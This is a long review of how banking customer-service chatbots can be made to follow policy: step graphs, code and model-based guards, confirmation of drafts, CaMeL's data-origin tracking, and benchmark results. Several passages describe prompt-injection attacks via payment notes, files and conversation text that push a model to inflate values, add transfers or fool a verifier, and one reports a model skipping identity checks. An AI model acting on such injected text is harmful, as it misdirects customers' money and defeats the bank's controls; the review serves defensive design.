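In the dynamic version, the model cannot approve a loan while it is checking identity, because it doesn't have the approval tool at that step. If the whole procedure is instead put in one system prompt, with the branches written as if-then sentences, the model can skip the risk assessment and go straight to approval.

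An attacker who controls the model can make it give any reply and make any call to the current step's tools. Persuading the model can't by itself move the conversation to a later step, because that depends only on tool results. But those results may depend on values the model supplied. Balaji and colleagues found that models sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using what the customer said, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer had given 720. An attacker might similarly get the model to enter a higher income, and the code would then correctly apply its condition to a false number. The bank can avoid this by basing the important conditions on records it looks up itself.

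The customer's "yes" to a transfer is a message, not a tool result, so the builder has to convert it into something the code can test. If the model does this by calling a tool that records the customer's consent, the bank is again relying on the model's interpretation of the message, much as it does in CALM. The bank should also keep payment notes out of the step that has the transfer tool.

Observe.AI uses this design in production to handle more than 6,000 calls a day. The same method can serve purposes other than security. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, 2026) describes a chatbot for practising job interviews. Software moves the conversation through five phases, from small talk to a closing summary, based on how many messages the user has sent. Each phase has its own system prompt, and the software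 also instructs the model on how simple its language and how emotional its tone should be.

### The model acts and a checker watches

A bank that doesn't want to rebuild its prompt-driven chatbot as a graph can keep the full policy in the system prompt and all the tools available, and add a checker that inspects what the model is about to do. The checker can be fixed code or another language model.

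*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM that uses fixed code written by a language model before the chatbot goes into service. The model reads the company's policy document, links each rule to the tool it governs, and makes up example requests that obey or break the rule. It then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard for each tool, revising the guard until the tests pass or the model runs out of attempts. When a customer later asks to cancel a flight, the guard for the cancellation tool runs just before the tool does. If the request breaks a rule, the guard blocks the call and returns an explanation to the chatbot's model so the model can change its plan.

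Such a guard gives the same answer every time, though that answer may be wrong, and hostile text in the conversation cannot change the guard. In the original tests, GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that people had linked to the airline's tools. Guards built from the human links passed an average of 82% of the researchers' handwritten tests, compared with 75% for guards built from the automatic links. Newer models would probably do better. Perhaps the best argument for this approach is that the bank can have someone read and correct the guards before any customer arrives.

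Langflow, a tool for building language-model applications, offers ToolGuard as a ready-made component, described in *Policies (Beta)*. The developer writes business policies in ordinary language, and the component generates the guard code, stores it and reuses it in later runs.

Some rules are hard to check from a tool call alone. The airline in Zwerdling and colleagues' example requires explicit confirmation before a cancellation, but the call doesn't show whether the customer gave it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counted 43 requirements in the airline policy used in a common test of such chatbots. For 29 of them, compliance depended on the conversation or on information the chatbot should have looked up earlier.

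They also give a small proof of why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a call complies with policy, given the call and everything that came before it. A guard that sees only the call has to give the same score to every history that ends in that call. Its average squared error therefore exceeds that of an ideal guard with the full history by at least the average variance of *p* among histories that end in the same call. Suppose that only half the conversations leading to a $55 transfer to John contain the customer's agreement. Then *p* is either 1 or 0, its variance is 0.25, and the guard's best option is to score every such transfer 0.5, which doesn't separate the permitted transfers from the others. More sophisticated code would not help, because the guard still couldn't see the earlier conversation. The proof does not show that a real checker with the full history would use that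 history well.

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to ToolGuard. Zwerdling and colleagues write that their guards have access to the conversation history, but Kang and colleagues write that the guards receive none of it. In a later paper, *POLICYGUIDE*, the same three researchers (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) list ToolGuard among the systems that can use the history. The design may allow for this even though the released guards don't use it. Even with access, fixed code has to recognise agreement in free text, and a list of keywords will eventually miss a customer who agrees by saying "go on then".

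PolicyGuard solves this problem with a second language model, the verifier. Whenever the chatbot's model calls a tool that would change a record, the software holds the call and sends the verifier the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message naming what is missing, for instance that the chatbot has not yet offered travel insurance. Its instructions are to trust only facts that a tool has confirmed, so a customer's claim to have gold status is not enough on its own.

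The verifier also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. The attacker has to get one model to make the call and another to approve it, which is harder than fooling one model, although two copies of the same model may share weaknesses. PolicyGuard also doesn't check lookups or promises. If the chatbot tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool, the verifier never runs. The checks also take time, and *NOMOS* (2026) found that a reimplementation of PolicyGuard made simulated conversations 74% longer.

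PolicyGuide addresses another limit, that a check on the final action may come too late. When a customer's phone has no service, a telecoms company's manual requires the chatbot to have the customer check the status bar, turn off airplane mode if it is on, and check the bar again. The customer takes these steps on the phone, so there may be no change to the company's records for a guard to inspect. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecoms requirements prescribe this kind of sequence, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

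They prove that an ideal checker can guarantee a valid procedure only if it runs before every point where the chatbot could first go wrong. This is close to common sense, but it implies that checking actions is enough exactly when every possible first mistake is an action that triggers the check.

PolicyGuide therefore tracks the whole procedure. Before the chatbot goes into service, a language model turns the policy into a graph of steps, which software and people then check. During a conversation:

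1. The customer sends a message.
2. The verifier, again a language model, reads the conversation, the graph and the stored position of each open request.
3. It moves along the graph until it reaches a step that the conversation has not satisfied, and writes advice about that step.
4. Code stores the new position, rejecting any step that isn't in the graph and any tool that isn't on the list.
5. The chatbot's model receives the advice and writes its reply.

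PolicyGuide is a weaker barrier than PolicyGuard. It removes the first unauthorised attempt to change a record after each customer message, and runs the verifier again to give corrective advice. The gate then switches off until the customer's next message, so the call goes through if the model immediately repeats it. If the verifier crashes, the chatbot carries on without it. Kang and colleagues describe the gate as advisory and say that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide is mainly useful when a model loses track of a long procedure. It offers little protection once an injection has taken control of the model, because the model can repeat the blocked call.

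It is also slow and fairly expensive. The verifier costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation. Simulated retail conversations averaged 194 seconds with PolicyGuide and 35 without it. Both times include the simulated customer and the tools, but a real customer would surely notice the difference.

Other researchers have returned to fixed checks but made them more rigorous. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and blocks any call that the policy forbids. In one set of tests it rejected 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. When it explained its refusals to the model, the share of tasks completed fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues object that in such systems a person or a model still has to translate the policy into formal rules, and a proof about the rules doesn't show that the translation was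 faithful. That is true, but an auditor can find a translation error in the rules file, whereas a verifier's misreadings arise anew in each conversation.

### The model drafts and code submits after the customer confirms

For an action as simple as a transfer, the bank can avoid most of this machinery by not letting the model perform the last step. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in a test environment for chatbots in regulated industries. The model can look up records, check conditions and prepare a draft, but it has no tool for submitting anything. The software shows the customer the draft's important fields, which in a card dispute are the transaction, merchant, amount and reason. Once the customer confirms them, code compares the draft with the confirmed values and submits it only if they match.

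A hostile payment note can then produce only a draft that needs the customer's approval. The note might still cause the model to describe the draft as a routine security check, which would encourage the customer to approve it. The bank should therefore show the recipient and amount in a box that the model cannot write in, with a button for the customer's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions in general, but warn that tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. Asking for confirmation many times a day also trains customers to approve out of habit.

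*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a hybrid design for assistants that work by writing code. Software scans the code before running it and, if it finds a sensitive tool, pauses until a person approves. The builder can also configure automatic approval, but then no person reviews the code.

Controlling the submission of a dispute does not control what the chatbot tells the customer beforehand. In some disputes, US rules require a bank to tell the customer that it needs written confirmation and where to send it. A chatbot can omit this and still file exactly the dispute that the customer confirmed. Yu and colleagues' software does not prevent such omissions or misleading promises, and only checks for them afterwards.

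Yu and colleagues compared the two arrangements by rescoring recorded conversations, and the benefit they found is easy to overstate. With one model, 20.8% of runs passed every check when code controlled submission, against 0.8% when the model could submit directly. But when checks on the submission mechanism itself were excluded, the second figure rose to 18.3%, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. Rescored recordings are also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it can submit. This design is justified because the code makes an unconfirmed submission impossible, not because it improves the chatbot's behavior in general.

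### CaMeL and the tracking of untrusted data

Confirming every action becomes tiresome when a task has many steps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to identify safe actions by tracking where their data came from.

The first step is to have the model plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The model commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another action, but it can still change the text of the email.

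CaMeL writes the plan as a small computer program. Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot, "Pay John back for dinner, the amount is in his note." CaMeL would proceed roughly like this:

1. A privileged model, which sees the customer's request but not the note, writes a program that fetches John's note, extracts an amount and transfers that amount to John.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
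3. For the extraction, it passes the note to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return text.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. The name John came from the customer, and the amount came from the note.
5. Before the transfer, a written policy checks these origins. The bank might allow a recipient only if the customer named the person, and require approval for any amount that came from someone else's text.

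John's note cannot redirect the money or add a second transfer, even if it completely controls the quarantined model's output. It can still inflate the amount, which is why the policy matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this design with a sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email would also permit an email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block that email because of where the data came from. The paper also criticises the use of Python for the programs, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

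*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows how much CaMeL's security depends on its policy checks. CaMeL blocked every attack in a series of reruns with the checks on, but when they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. In two other successful attacks, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but the file's contents determined which tools it used.

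This protection leaves many legitimate tasks unfinished. Chang and colleagues generated new attack cases from their nine properties and found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the legitimate tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages suggest that there were only about forty cases, in which case the difference in security is one successful attack against three. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to attribute to a small sample.

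*CapLite* (2026) reports a larger test on fifteen small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed a little over a quarter of its tasks under attack. Three looser defences completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks. CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an assistant with no defence, so it would cost roughly three times as much to run. These figures may make CaMeL look somewhat worse than it is, because *CapLite* proposes a cheaper rival and small models are presumably worse at writing programs.

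*MetaPermit* (2026) traces unfinished tasks to three requirements: the model has to write one complete, valid program, the interpreter has to accept it, and every call has to carry data of permitted origin. An ordinary assistant can read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles the output before any output exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns to perform reasonably well. Writing these descriptions is a modest job that a bank would do once, so some of the failures are avoidable.

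### What each division costs in flexibility

Suppose a customer writes, "Send John his third of last night's dinner." A purely prompt-driven chatbot with access to the customer's payments can find the $84 restaurant bill, divide it by three and transfer $28. But it may also transfer the wrong amount, or follow an instruction in text it reads while carrying out the request.

CALM can probably manage this in two turns. It has separate flows for showing payments and making transfers, but none that combines them, so it would show the customer the $84 and the customer would then request the transfer. An action-selector chatbot never reads the bill, so the customer has to do the arithmetic. If a request fits no flow, both can only apologise or hand over to a person, however capable their models are.

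In the step-by-step design, the answer depends on whether the builder gave one step access to both the payment history and the draft of the transfer. Customers can talk freely within a step, but they can leave it only by the routes in the graph. The design suits a loan application, where everyone has to go through the same stages, better than it suits a customer who wants three unrelated things at once.

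A checker leaves the model free to find the bill and do the sum. The bank loses flexibility only when the checker blocks something legitimate, which Kang and colleagues say ToolGuard's guards do too often. The bank must also either keep fixed guards up to date or accept the delay and expense of a second model.

Confirming a drafted transfer takes little effort when the customer only has to press a button. It takes more over the telephone, where the customer has to listen to every detail before agreeing. Requiring confirmation also rules out tasks that should run without the customer present, such as paying John his share whenever a bill arrives, unless the customer can approve a series of payments in advance.

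CaMeL could in principle find the bill, divide it and make the transfer in one go. But if the customer paid two restaurants last night, an ordinary assistant would see both payments and could ask which one to split. CaMeL's program can ask only if the model included that case before it saw the payments.

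## Studies of what it takes to build and change each kind of chatbot

A bank has to build its chatbot and then update it as its fees, forms and policies change. The evidence on how much work this takes is fairly limited, and the most direct comparison comes from Rasa, which tested its own product.

### CALM against an intent-based chatbot

Bocklisch and colleagues built two versions of an assistant for a bank account with travel rewards. One used CALM, their hybrid system in which a language model translates messages into commands, and the other used intents. Both had to handle transfers, contacts, recurring payments and replacement cards, and search for restaurants and hotels. The team wrote 71 test conversations, averaging about eight turns each, and used them to guide development of both versions.

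The CALM version passed 68 of the tests (95.8%), and the intent-based version passed 34 (47.9%). CALM also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 versus 1,713).

Nearly all of the gap came from conversations in which the customer strays from the expected path. CALM passed every test in the largest group, 24 conversations that appear to be the straightforward ones, and the intent-based version passed 22. The other 47 tests included corrections, digressions and messages too vague to assign to a task. CALM passed 44 of these and the intent-based version passed 12.

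The 1,169 lines leave out CALM's ready-made flows for such detours, which Rasa had already written. A bank that buys CALM does save this work, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a language model from that of a good library. Someone could also write a library that handles corrections for intent-based chatbots, though it would help less with vague messages, since a word like "card" doesn't point to any one intent.

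The pass rates also depend on when the developers stopped. They could see every test, so they could presumably have made the intent-based version pass more of them by writing more code. Bocklisch and colleagues describe the two versions as the product of similar effort, which would mean that finishing the intent-based version would take much more than its 1,713 lines. But the people who chose the stopping point work for the company that sells CALM.

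Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that lines of code are a crude measure of effort, and that their impression that CALM is easier to work with should be tested with outside developers. Their conversations vary what customers do but not how they phrase it, so they recommend running both versions side by side with real customers. The result is good evidence that detours take a lot of work to build by hand, but the exact ratio means little.

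### Writing the task as a prompt

Rasa's test did not include a purely prompt-driven chatbot. Zeng and Yan rewrote some of Rasa's banking tasks as prompts but ran no tests. Still, their prompt for blocking a card shows how easily a step can be left out. Every route through Rasa's flow ends with an action that updates the card's status. Zeng and Yan instruct the model to call the function that does this if the customer declines a new card or says the address is wrong. But if the customer wants a new card and confirms the address, they only instruct the model to say that the card will be sent there. A model that followed these instructions literally would leave the old card's status unchanged in the most ordinary case, which is serious if a thief has the card.

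A good model may well call the function anyway, since its job, as described at the start of the prompt, is to help users block their cards. A developer could make the same mistake in a flow. But a flow is a graph, so a short program can check that every route reaches the update, and there is no equally reliable check for instructions written in English.

Two studies from 2023 described how people struggled to get the behaviour they wanted from GPT-3, a model now long out of date. In *Herding AI Cats*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wei and colleagues (2023) tried to build a chatbot that gives cooking instructions in the style of the presenter Carla Lalli. They could often find an instruction that produced a particular behaviour, but its effect depended heavily on its phrasing and position in the prompt. Instructions that worked separately sometimes failed when combined. It was also very hard to get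 the model to say that it didn't know something. The team's prompts became so prescriptive that the chatbot lost much of the flexibility that had made a language model attractive.

Unlike that experienced team, the people who used the same design tool in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) were not AI experts. They instructed the model as they would a person, and found the habit hard to drop. They also drew general conclusions from single replies, so one success could convince them that an instruction worked. A single test is reasonable for a hand-written rule, which behaves the same way each time, but a language model's replies to the same prompt can vary.

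Models have improved greatly since then, and many of the old difficulties have probably shrunk, but *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) suggests that they remain. Cho's chatbot asks mechanics students to predict what will happen in an everyday scene, such as on a city bus or at an ice rink. It then changes one detail and asks again, to see whether students who had the right idea still apply it. This works only if the chatbot never reveals whether the first answer was right.

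Developing the chatbot took eight versions of the prompt and more than 40 conversations with simulated students. The chatbot kept giving the answer away through praise, the length of its replies or how quickly it moved on. When Cho listed phrases of praise for the chatbot to avoid, it praised students more. Material from a single worked example in the prompt appeared in unrelated conversations. Most of the final design rules came from failures that Cho had not foreseen from reading the prompt.

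Cho also wrote the simulated students and the scoring rules, the same family of models generated both the students' and the chatbot's messages, and no real student has used the chatbot. With these limits, the test shows that such failures still occur, but not how often. A rule-based chatbot would have avoided the praise by sending the same template after every answer, but it would have struggled to judge a student's explanation.

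### Letting a second model play the user

If builders test too little, software can do some of the testing for them. Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni (2025), in *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*, describe VisionForge, a tool for specifying what a chatbot should avoid. It works as follows:

1. The builder enters a system prompt and one thing the chatbot must not do.
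2. A second language model plays a user and talks to the chatbot.
3. The tool flags conversations in which the chatbot does the forbidden thing, and looks for the user's messages that set it off.
4. A language model rewrites the prompt, adding instructions for each of these triggers.

Twelve people with experience of writing prompts each built two chatbots, one with VisionForge and one with an ordinary editing screen. One chatbot had to criticise poems without complimenting them. The other had to tell prospective graduate students about a professor without suggesting that they contact the professor directly. Park and colleagues then ran ten simulated conversations with each chatbot and scored it out of 100 on how well it avoided the forbidden behaviour.

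| Median result | VisionForge | Ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance score, poetry | 93 | 44 |
| Avoidance score, graduate advice | 96 | 77 |
| Topics explored, poetry | 6 | 3 |
| Topics explored, graduate advice | 10 | 4 |
| Minutes spent | 13.5 | 9.3 |

The wider range of topics is a plausible reason for the better scores. Two people using the ordinary screen never got their graduate-advice chatbot to make the mistake, so they saw little reason to change the prompt. But VisionForge's users also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the improvement. The scoring also favours VisionForge, because the simulated users in the scoring were much like those the tool uses to revise its prompts.

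Park and colleagues therefore had 60 crowd workers try the poetry chatbots without knowing which tool had produced each one. Thirty used them normally and thirty tried to extract compliments. The VisionForge chatbots scored 38 points higher in the second group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but only about 7 points higher in normal use, which could easily be chance. Several normal users had asked for advice or sample poems instead of sharing their own, so the chatbot had nothing to compliment. Neither group rated the two kinds of chatbot significantly differently for helpfulness, accuracy, reliability or informativeness.

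The builders did not notice the benefit. They reported about the same success with both tools, and some felt more in control when they typed the test messages themselves. This is a small laboratory study, and professionals with something to lose would probably test more carefully. Still, a builder's confidence in a prompt seems to be a poor guide to how well the prompt works.

The best poetry prompt came from the ordinary screen and scored 94. It was five sentences long and ended with an instruction in capital letters not to give compliments. VisionForge's worst poetry prompt scored 58, although it was much longer and gave examples of compliments to avoid, such as "I love this verse". This fits Cho's experience with forbidden phrases, but the two prompts differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

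For the graduate-advice task, two short prompts from the ordinary screen scored 46 and 94. Park and colleagues credit the higher score to a phrase telling the chatbot that it knows a lot about the professor. They may be right, since a chatbot that can answer a question has less reason to refer the student elsewhere. But the rest of the wording in the two prompts differs too, and Park and colleagues didn't test the phrase by itself.

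### Retesting after a change

In regression testing, software developers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. This suits flows well because the same commands or intents, with the same account data, always lead to the same result, so one run of each test is enough. An intent classifier needs retesting whenever the builder retrains it, but between changes a given message normally gets the same label.

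Tests of a prompt-driven chatbot need to be repeated, because a fault may appear in only some runs. Suppose an edit causes the chatbot to skip the confirmation question in 5% of transfers. There is a 95% chance that the fault won't appear in a single test conversation, and about a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. The bank would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running each of Rasa's 71 tests 59 times would take more than 4,000 conversations.

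Software can hold these conversations quite cheaply, but they still need grading. CALM's are fairly easy to grade, because a program can compare the model's commands with the expected ones. Free-text replies are harder. In another project that Zamfirescu-Pereira worked on, people needed criteria to judge a model's outputs, but had to judge some outputs before they could settle on the criteria, so the bank can't write all its tests in advance.

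Test scores can also change when an edit leaves a prompt's wording untouched. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the whitespace in one part of a prompt, in ten different ways, and tested two small models on 240 questions. One model's score changed by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and the other's by −1.7 to +4.2. Running the same prompt again changed whether the answer was correct on only 2 of 180 questions, so the whitespace probably caused most of this variation. If a builder rewrites an instruction and the score rises by three points, the new wording may therefore be no better than the old. Larger models' scores may vary less, and the experiment used benchmark questions rather than customer conversations.

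Edits can also make a prompt contradict itself. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompt changes in software projects, found eight cases of this. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a later edit added "Keep it short!" In another case, an edit changed the model's output, but not as the developers intended. The study recommends keeping old versions of prompts and documenting changes, as developers do with code.

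Zeng and Yan favour prompts but advise against putting everything into one, because a single prompt becomes harder to debug and maintain as the business policy changes. They give each task its own prompt and have a model choose between them. Adding a line about lost cards then can't affect how the chatbot removes a payee, as long as the model still chooses the right prompt.

A builder can't predict a prompt's effects just by reading it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites research showing that models don't consistently follow system prompts, particularly when conversations are long or instructions are complex, and concludes that people have to test what a prompt does.

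The bank may have to retest even if it has changed nothing. If it rents its language model from another company and that company replaces the model, the same prompt may produce different behaviour. Instructions the bank added to correct the old model's behaviour may be unnecessary with the new one, or may overcorrect it. *What's the Difference?* (2025) proposes using patterns in tokens to help people spot the effects of a new prompt or model, but the bank still has to decide which differences matter.

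A hybrid chatbot is less exposed to changes in the language model. Bocklisch and colleagues designed CALM so that developers could adopt a new model without rewriting their flows. GPT-4 did better than the other models they tried, and a new model may translate some messages into different commands, but a bank's transfer flow will still ask for confirmation. An intent classifier that the bank trained and runs itself doesn't change until the bank retrains it.

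### Which costs move and which disappear

With CALM or a prompt-driven chatbot, the bank no longer has to label example messages or keep hundreds of intents apart. But it also loses a convenient way to fix mistakes. When a classifier mislabels a customer's message, the bank can correct the label and add the message to the training data. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that CALM has no established equivalent, apart from editing prompts.

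A milder version of the sorting problem can also return in a large CALM assistant. When there are too many flow descriptions for the model to read at once, CALM first selects those most similar to the customer's message, and may leave out the right one. In Rasa's experiments the right flow was always among the top 20. The bank assistant had only 14 flows, so this would always be true of it, and Bocklisch and colleagues don't say whether they used a larger one.

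With CALM, Rasa does most of the work of handling corrections and interruptions once for all its customers. In a prompt-driven chatbot the model handles them, so the bank has less code to write but more behaviour to test. The bank's lawyers can approve a template once, before launch, but they have to keep checking a model's replies for as long as the chatbot runs, and they can only check a sample. Working out the business policy takes about the same effort in every design.

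A prompt-driven chatbot is therefore probably the least work where mistakes do little harm, as with the museum's opening hours. For a bank, the first version may be quick to write but take more work over several years than a rule-based chatbot, because each important edit and each new model requires another round of testing.

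## Tests of policy compliance with simulated customers

A bank that retests its chatbot after every change and researchers who compare chatbot designs both need thousands of conversations, which they can't ask real customers to supply. They usually use a simulated customer instead, a language model that plays the user.

### How the tests work

Many of these tests build on τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A run goes roughly as follows:

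1. The simulated customer gets a written goal and some private facts, such as a booking number and a wish to fly a day earlier.
2. The chatbot gets the company's policy and a set of tools that read and change a made-up database.
3. The two exchange messages, and the chatbot calls tools along the way.
4. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the state that a correct conversation would have produced.

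In some tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the chatbot should refuse and leave the records unchanged. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company. Its simulated customers can also take actions themselves, such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

Showing the model the first half of a correct conversation and grading only its next message takes less work than simulating the whole conversation, but Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* that it can be very misleading. After they trained four small models on about a thousand generated support conversations, the average share of next messages that a grader accepted rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. But when the models had to continue from their own earlier messages, the best of them completed only 8 of 77 workflows that needed tools. The scoring required exact tool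 calls and may have rejected some valid alternatives. Large models do far better, but they also have to continue from their own early mistakes.

A chatbot that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks a system completes in all of *k* repeated runs. If each run has an 80% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

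To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They calculate the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and average it over the tasks. Suppose a chatbot succeeds in three of four runs of a task, so its pass^1 on that task is 3/4. Four runs make six pairs, three of which contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 1/2. Its pass^4 is zero because one of the four runs failed.

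Real results usually fall less steeply than the 80% example suggests. In tests by Kang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of single runs on retail tasks, and its pass^4 was 60%, well above 41%. The drop was smaller because tasks differ in difficulty, and the model completed some nearly every time and others hardly ever. This helps a bank because a few bad tasks are easier to find and fix than an occasional failure that could occur anywhere.

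### One long prompt or one step at a time

Balaji and colleagues built JourneyBench, a test published in January 2026, to compare their step-by-step design with a single system prompt containing the whole procedure.

The researchers had a language model write procedures for ten kinds of business, and five call-centre workers reviewed each one. All five approved four of the procedures, and the researchers used three of these, for an online shop, a loan application and a telecoms company. Software listed every route through each procedure and, for each one, fixed the tools' replies in advance so that a correct chatbot would follow it. For example, the risk tool returns "high" when the test concerns the branch for risky applicants. This produced 703 conversations. In some, everything works; in others, a tool fails; and in the rest, the customer lacks information the chatbot needs.

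A conversation scores zero if the chatbot's tool calls differ from the expected sequence, even if the only difference is an extra, harmless lookup. Otherwise, the score is the share of values in the calls that are correct, so a chatbot that gets nine of ten values right scores 0.9.

| Model (one prompt / step by step) | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
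| GPT-4o | 0.871 / 0.873 | 0.511 / 0.857 | 0.309 / 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 / 0.718 | 0.326 / 0.816 | 0.263 / 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 / 0.504 | 0.285 / 0.776 | 0.240 / 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 / 0.311 | 0.264 / 0.345 | 0.256 / 0.332 |

With GPT-4o, the two designs perform equally well when the conversation goes smoothly, but the single prompt does much worse when a problem comes up. In one conversation, a telecoms customer didn't have their customer ID to hand. GPT-4o with the single prompt said this was no problem and offered to check for an outage before verifying the customer, which broke the procedure. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, using the step-by-step design, insisted on the ID.

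Many customers would prefer GPT-4o's answer, and telling a stranger that an area has an outage does little harm. The same behavior would be serious in the loan procedure, where later steps decide who gets money. JourneyBench scores both mistakes as zero, so it measures how often a chatbot departs from the procedure but not how much each departure matters.

The weaker models did not all follow GPT-4o's pattern. With the step-by-step design, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled even when nothing went wrong, which suggests that it couldn't handle the long prompt at all. Llama 3.3 gained only a little from the design in any situation. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did better in the step-by-step design when a tool failed than when every tool worked. This is probably because the expected sequence ends at the failure, so a chatbot that stops there has fewer chances to make a mistake.

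The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, also made mistakes. In one conversation it invented a payment method that was not in its instructions, and in another it said goodbye before finishing its task. Invented values are especially damaging in the tests with missing information, because the chatbot then carries on and scores zero for the customer's error. This may partly explain why no model scored above 0.530 on those tests. Balaji and colleagues do not report how often such errors occurred.

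All four models date from 2024, and the team's employer, Observe.AI, sells the step-by-step design. The tie with GPT-4o already suggests that a good model can follow a long prompt when the conversation goes smoothly. A current model might also handle failed tools and missing information better, and the step-by-step design would then help less.

### Guiding a newer model

Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. They ran each task four times, with the older GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. They compared the model alone, with the policy in its prompt, to the same model with each of their two checkers. PolicyGuard checks changes to records, and PolicyGuide follows a flow chart and gives advice.

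| pass^4 | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.460 | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| With PolicyGuard | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.202 |
| With PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuide raised the average pass^4 across the three businesses from 0.42 to 0.62. About 70% of that improvement came from telecoms, the business whose policy most often requires steps in a fixed order. PolicyGuide's gain in retail could easily be due to chance. PolicyGuard hardly helped in telecoms, where there is often no record change for it to check.

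To test whether the flow chart alone would be enough, the team put it in the chatbot's own prompt and removed the second model. On a subset of 40 telecoms tasks, this raised pass^4 from 0.250 to 0.325, compared with 0.675 for the full PolicyGuide. On 40 retail tasks, it lowered the score from 0.575 to 0.350. Keeping the second model but giving it the policy text without the flow chart produced 0.350 in telecoms and no change in retail. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a separate model track its place in an explicit chart.

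Results on 40 tasks are fairly noisy. PolicyGuide seems to add 0.150 to pass^4 on the retail subset, but it adds 0.018 on all 114 retail tasks. The telecoms gain is too large to be due to this noise.

A figure from OpenAI gives a more serious reason to doubt the telecoms result. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model scored 98.9% on the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, but in the tests by Kang and colleagues, the same model without a checker succeeded in only 38.4% of single runs. The most likely explanation is a difference in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies. OpenAI probably used a high setting, and Kang's team may have used a low one or none. Differences in the prompts or the simulated customer could also have contributed.

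If a bank can get close to 99% by letting the model think for longer, it has little need of PolicyGuide for tasks like these. Both methods take extra time, so a fair comparison would give the unguided model the same extra time and money as PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of checker. On the airline tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a pass^4 of 0.720 with no checker, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.620 with PolicyGuide. Adding either PolicyGuard or PolicyGuide to Claude raised its score to 0.780.

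### What fixed guards block

The airline tests also included ToolGuard, whose guards are fixed code that a language model wrote in advance from the policy. The chatbot has to avoid a forbidden change in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and complete a permitted one in the other 26.

| Share of airline runs | Forbidden change avoided | Permitted change completed | Permitted change completed in all four runs |
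|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.192 |
| With ToolGuard | 0.969 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| With PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.192 |
| With PolicyGuide | 0.979 | 0.587 | 0.346 |

ToolGuard stopped most of the forbidden changes that the model would otherwise have made, but it also roughly halved the number of permitted changes the model completed. In the 104 runs where the customer's request was permitted, the model completed the change 45 times alone and 22 times with ToolGuard. Twenty of those 22 came from five tasks that succeeded in every run. In the other 84 runs, the model with ToolGuard completed only two changes.

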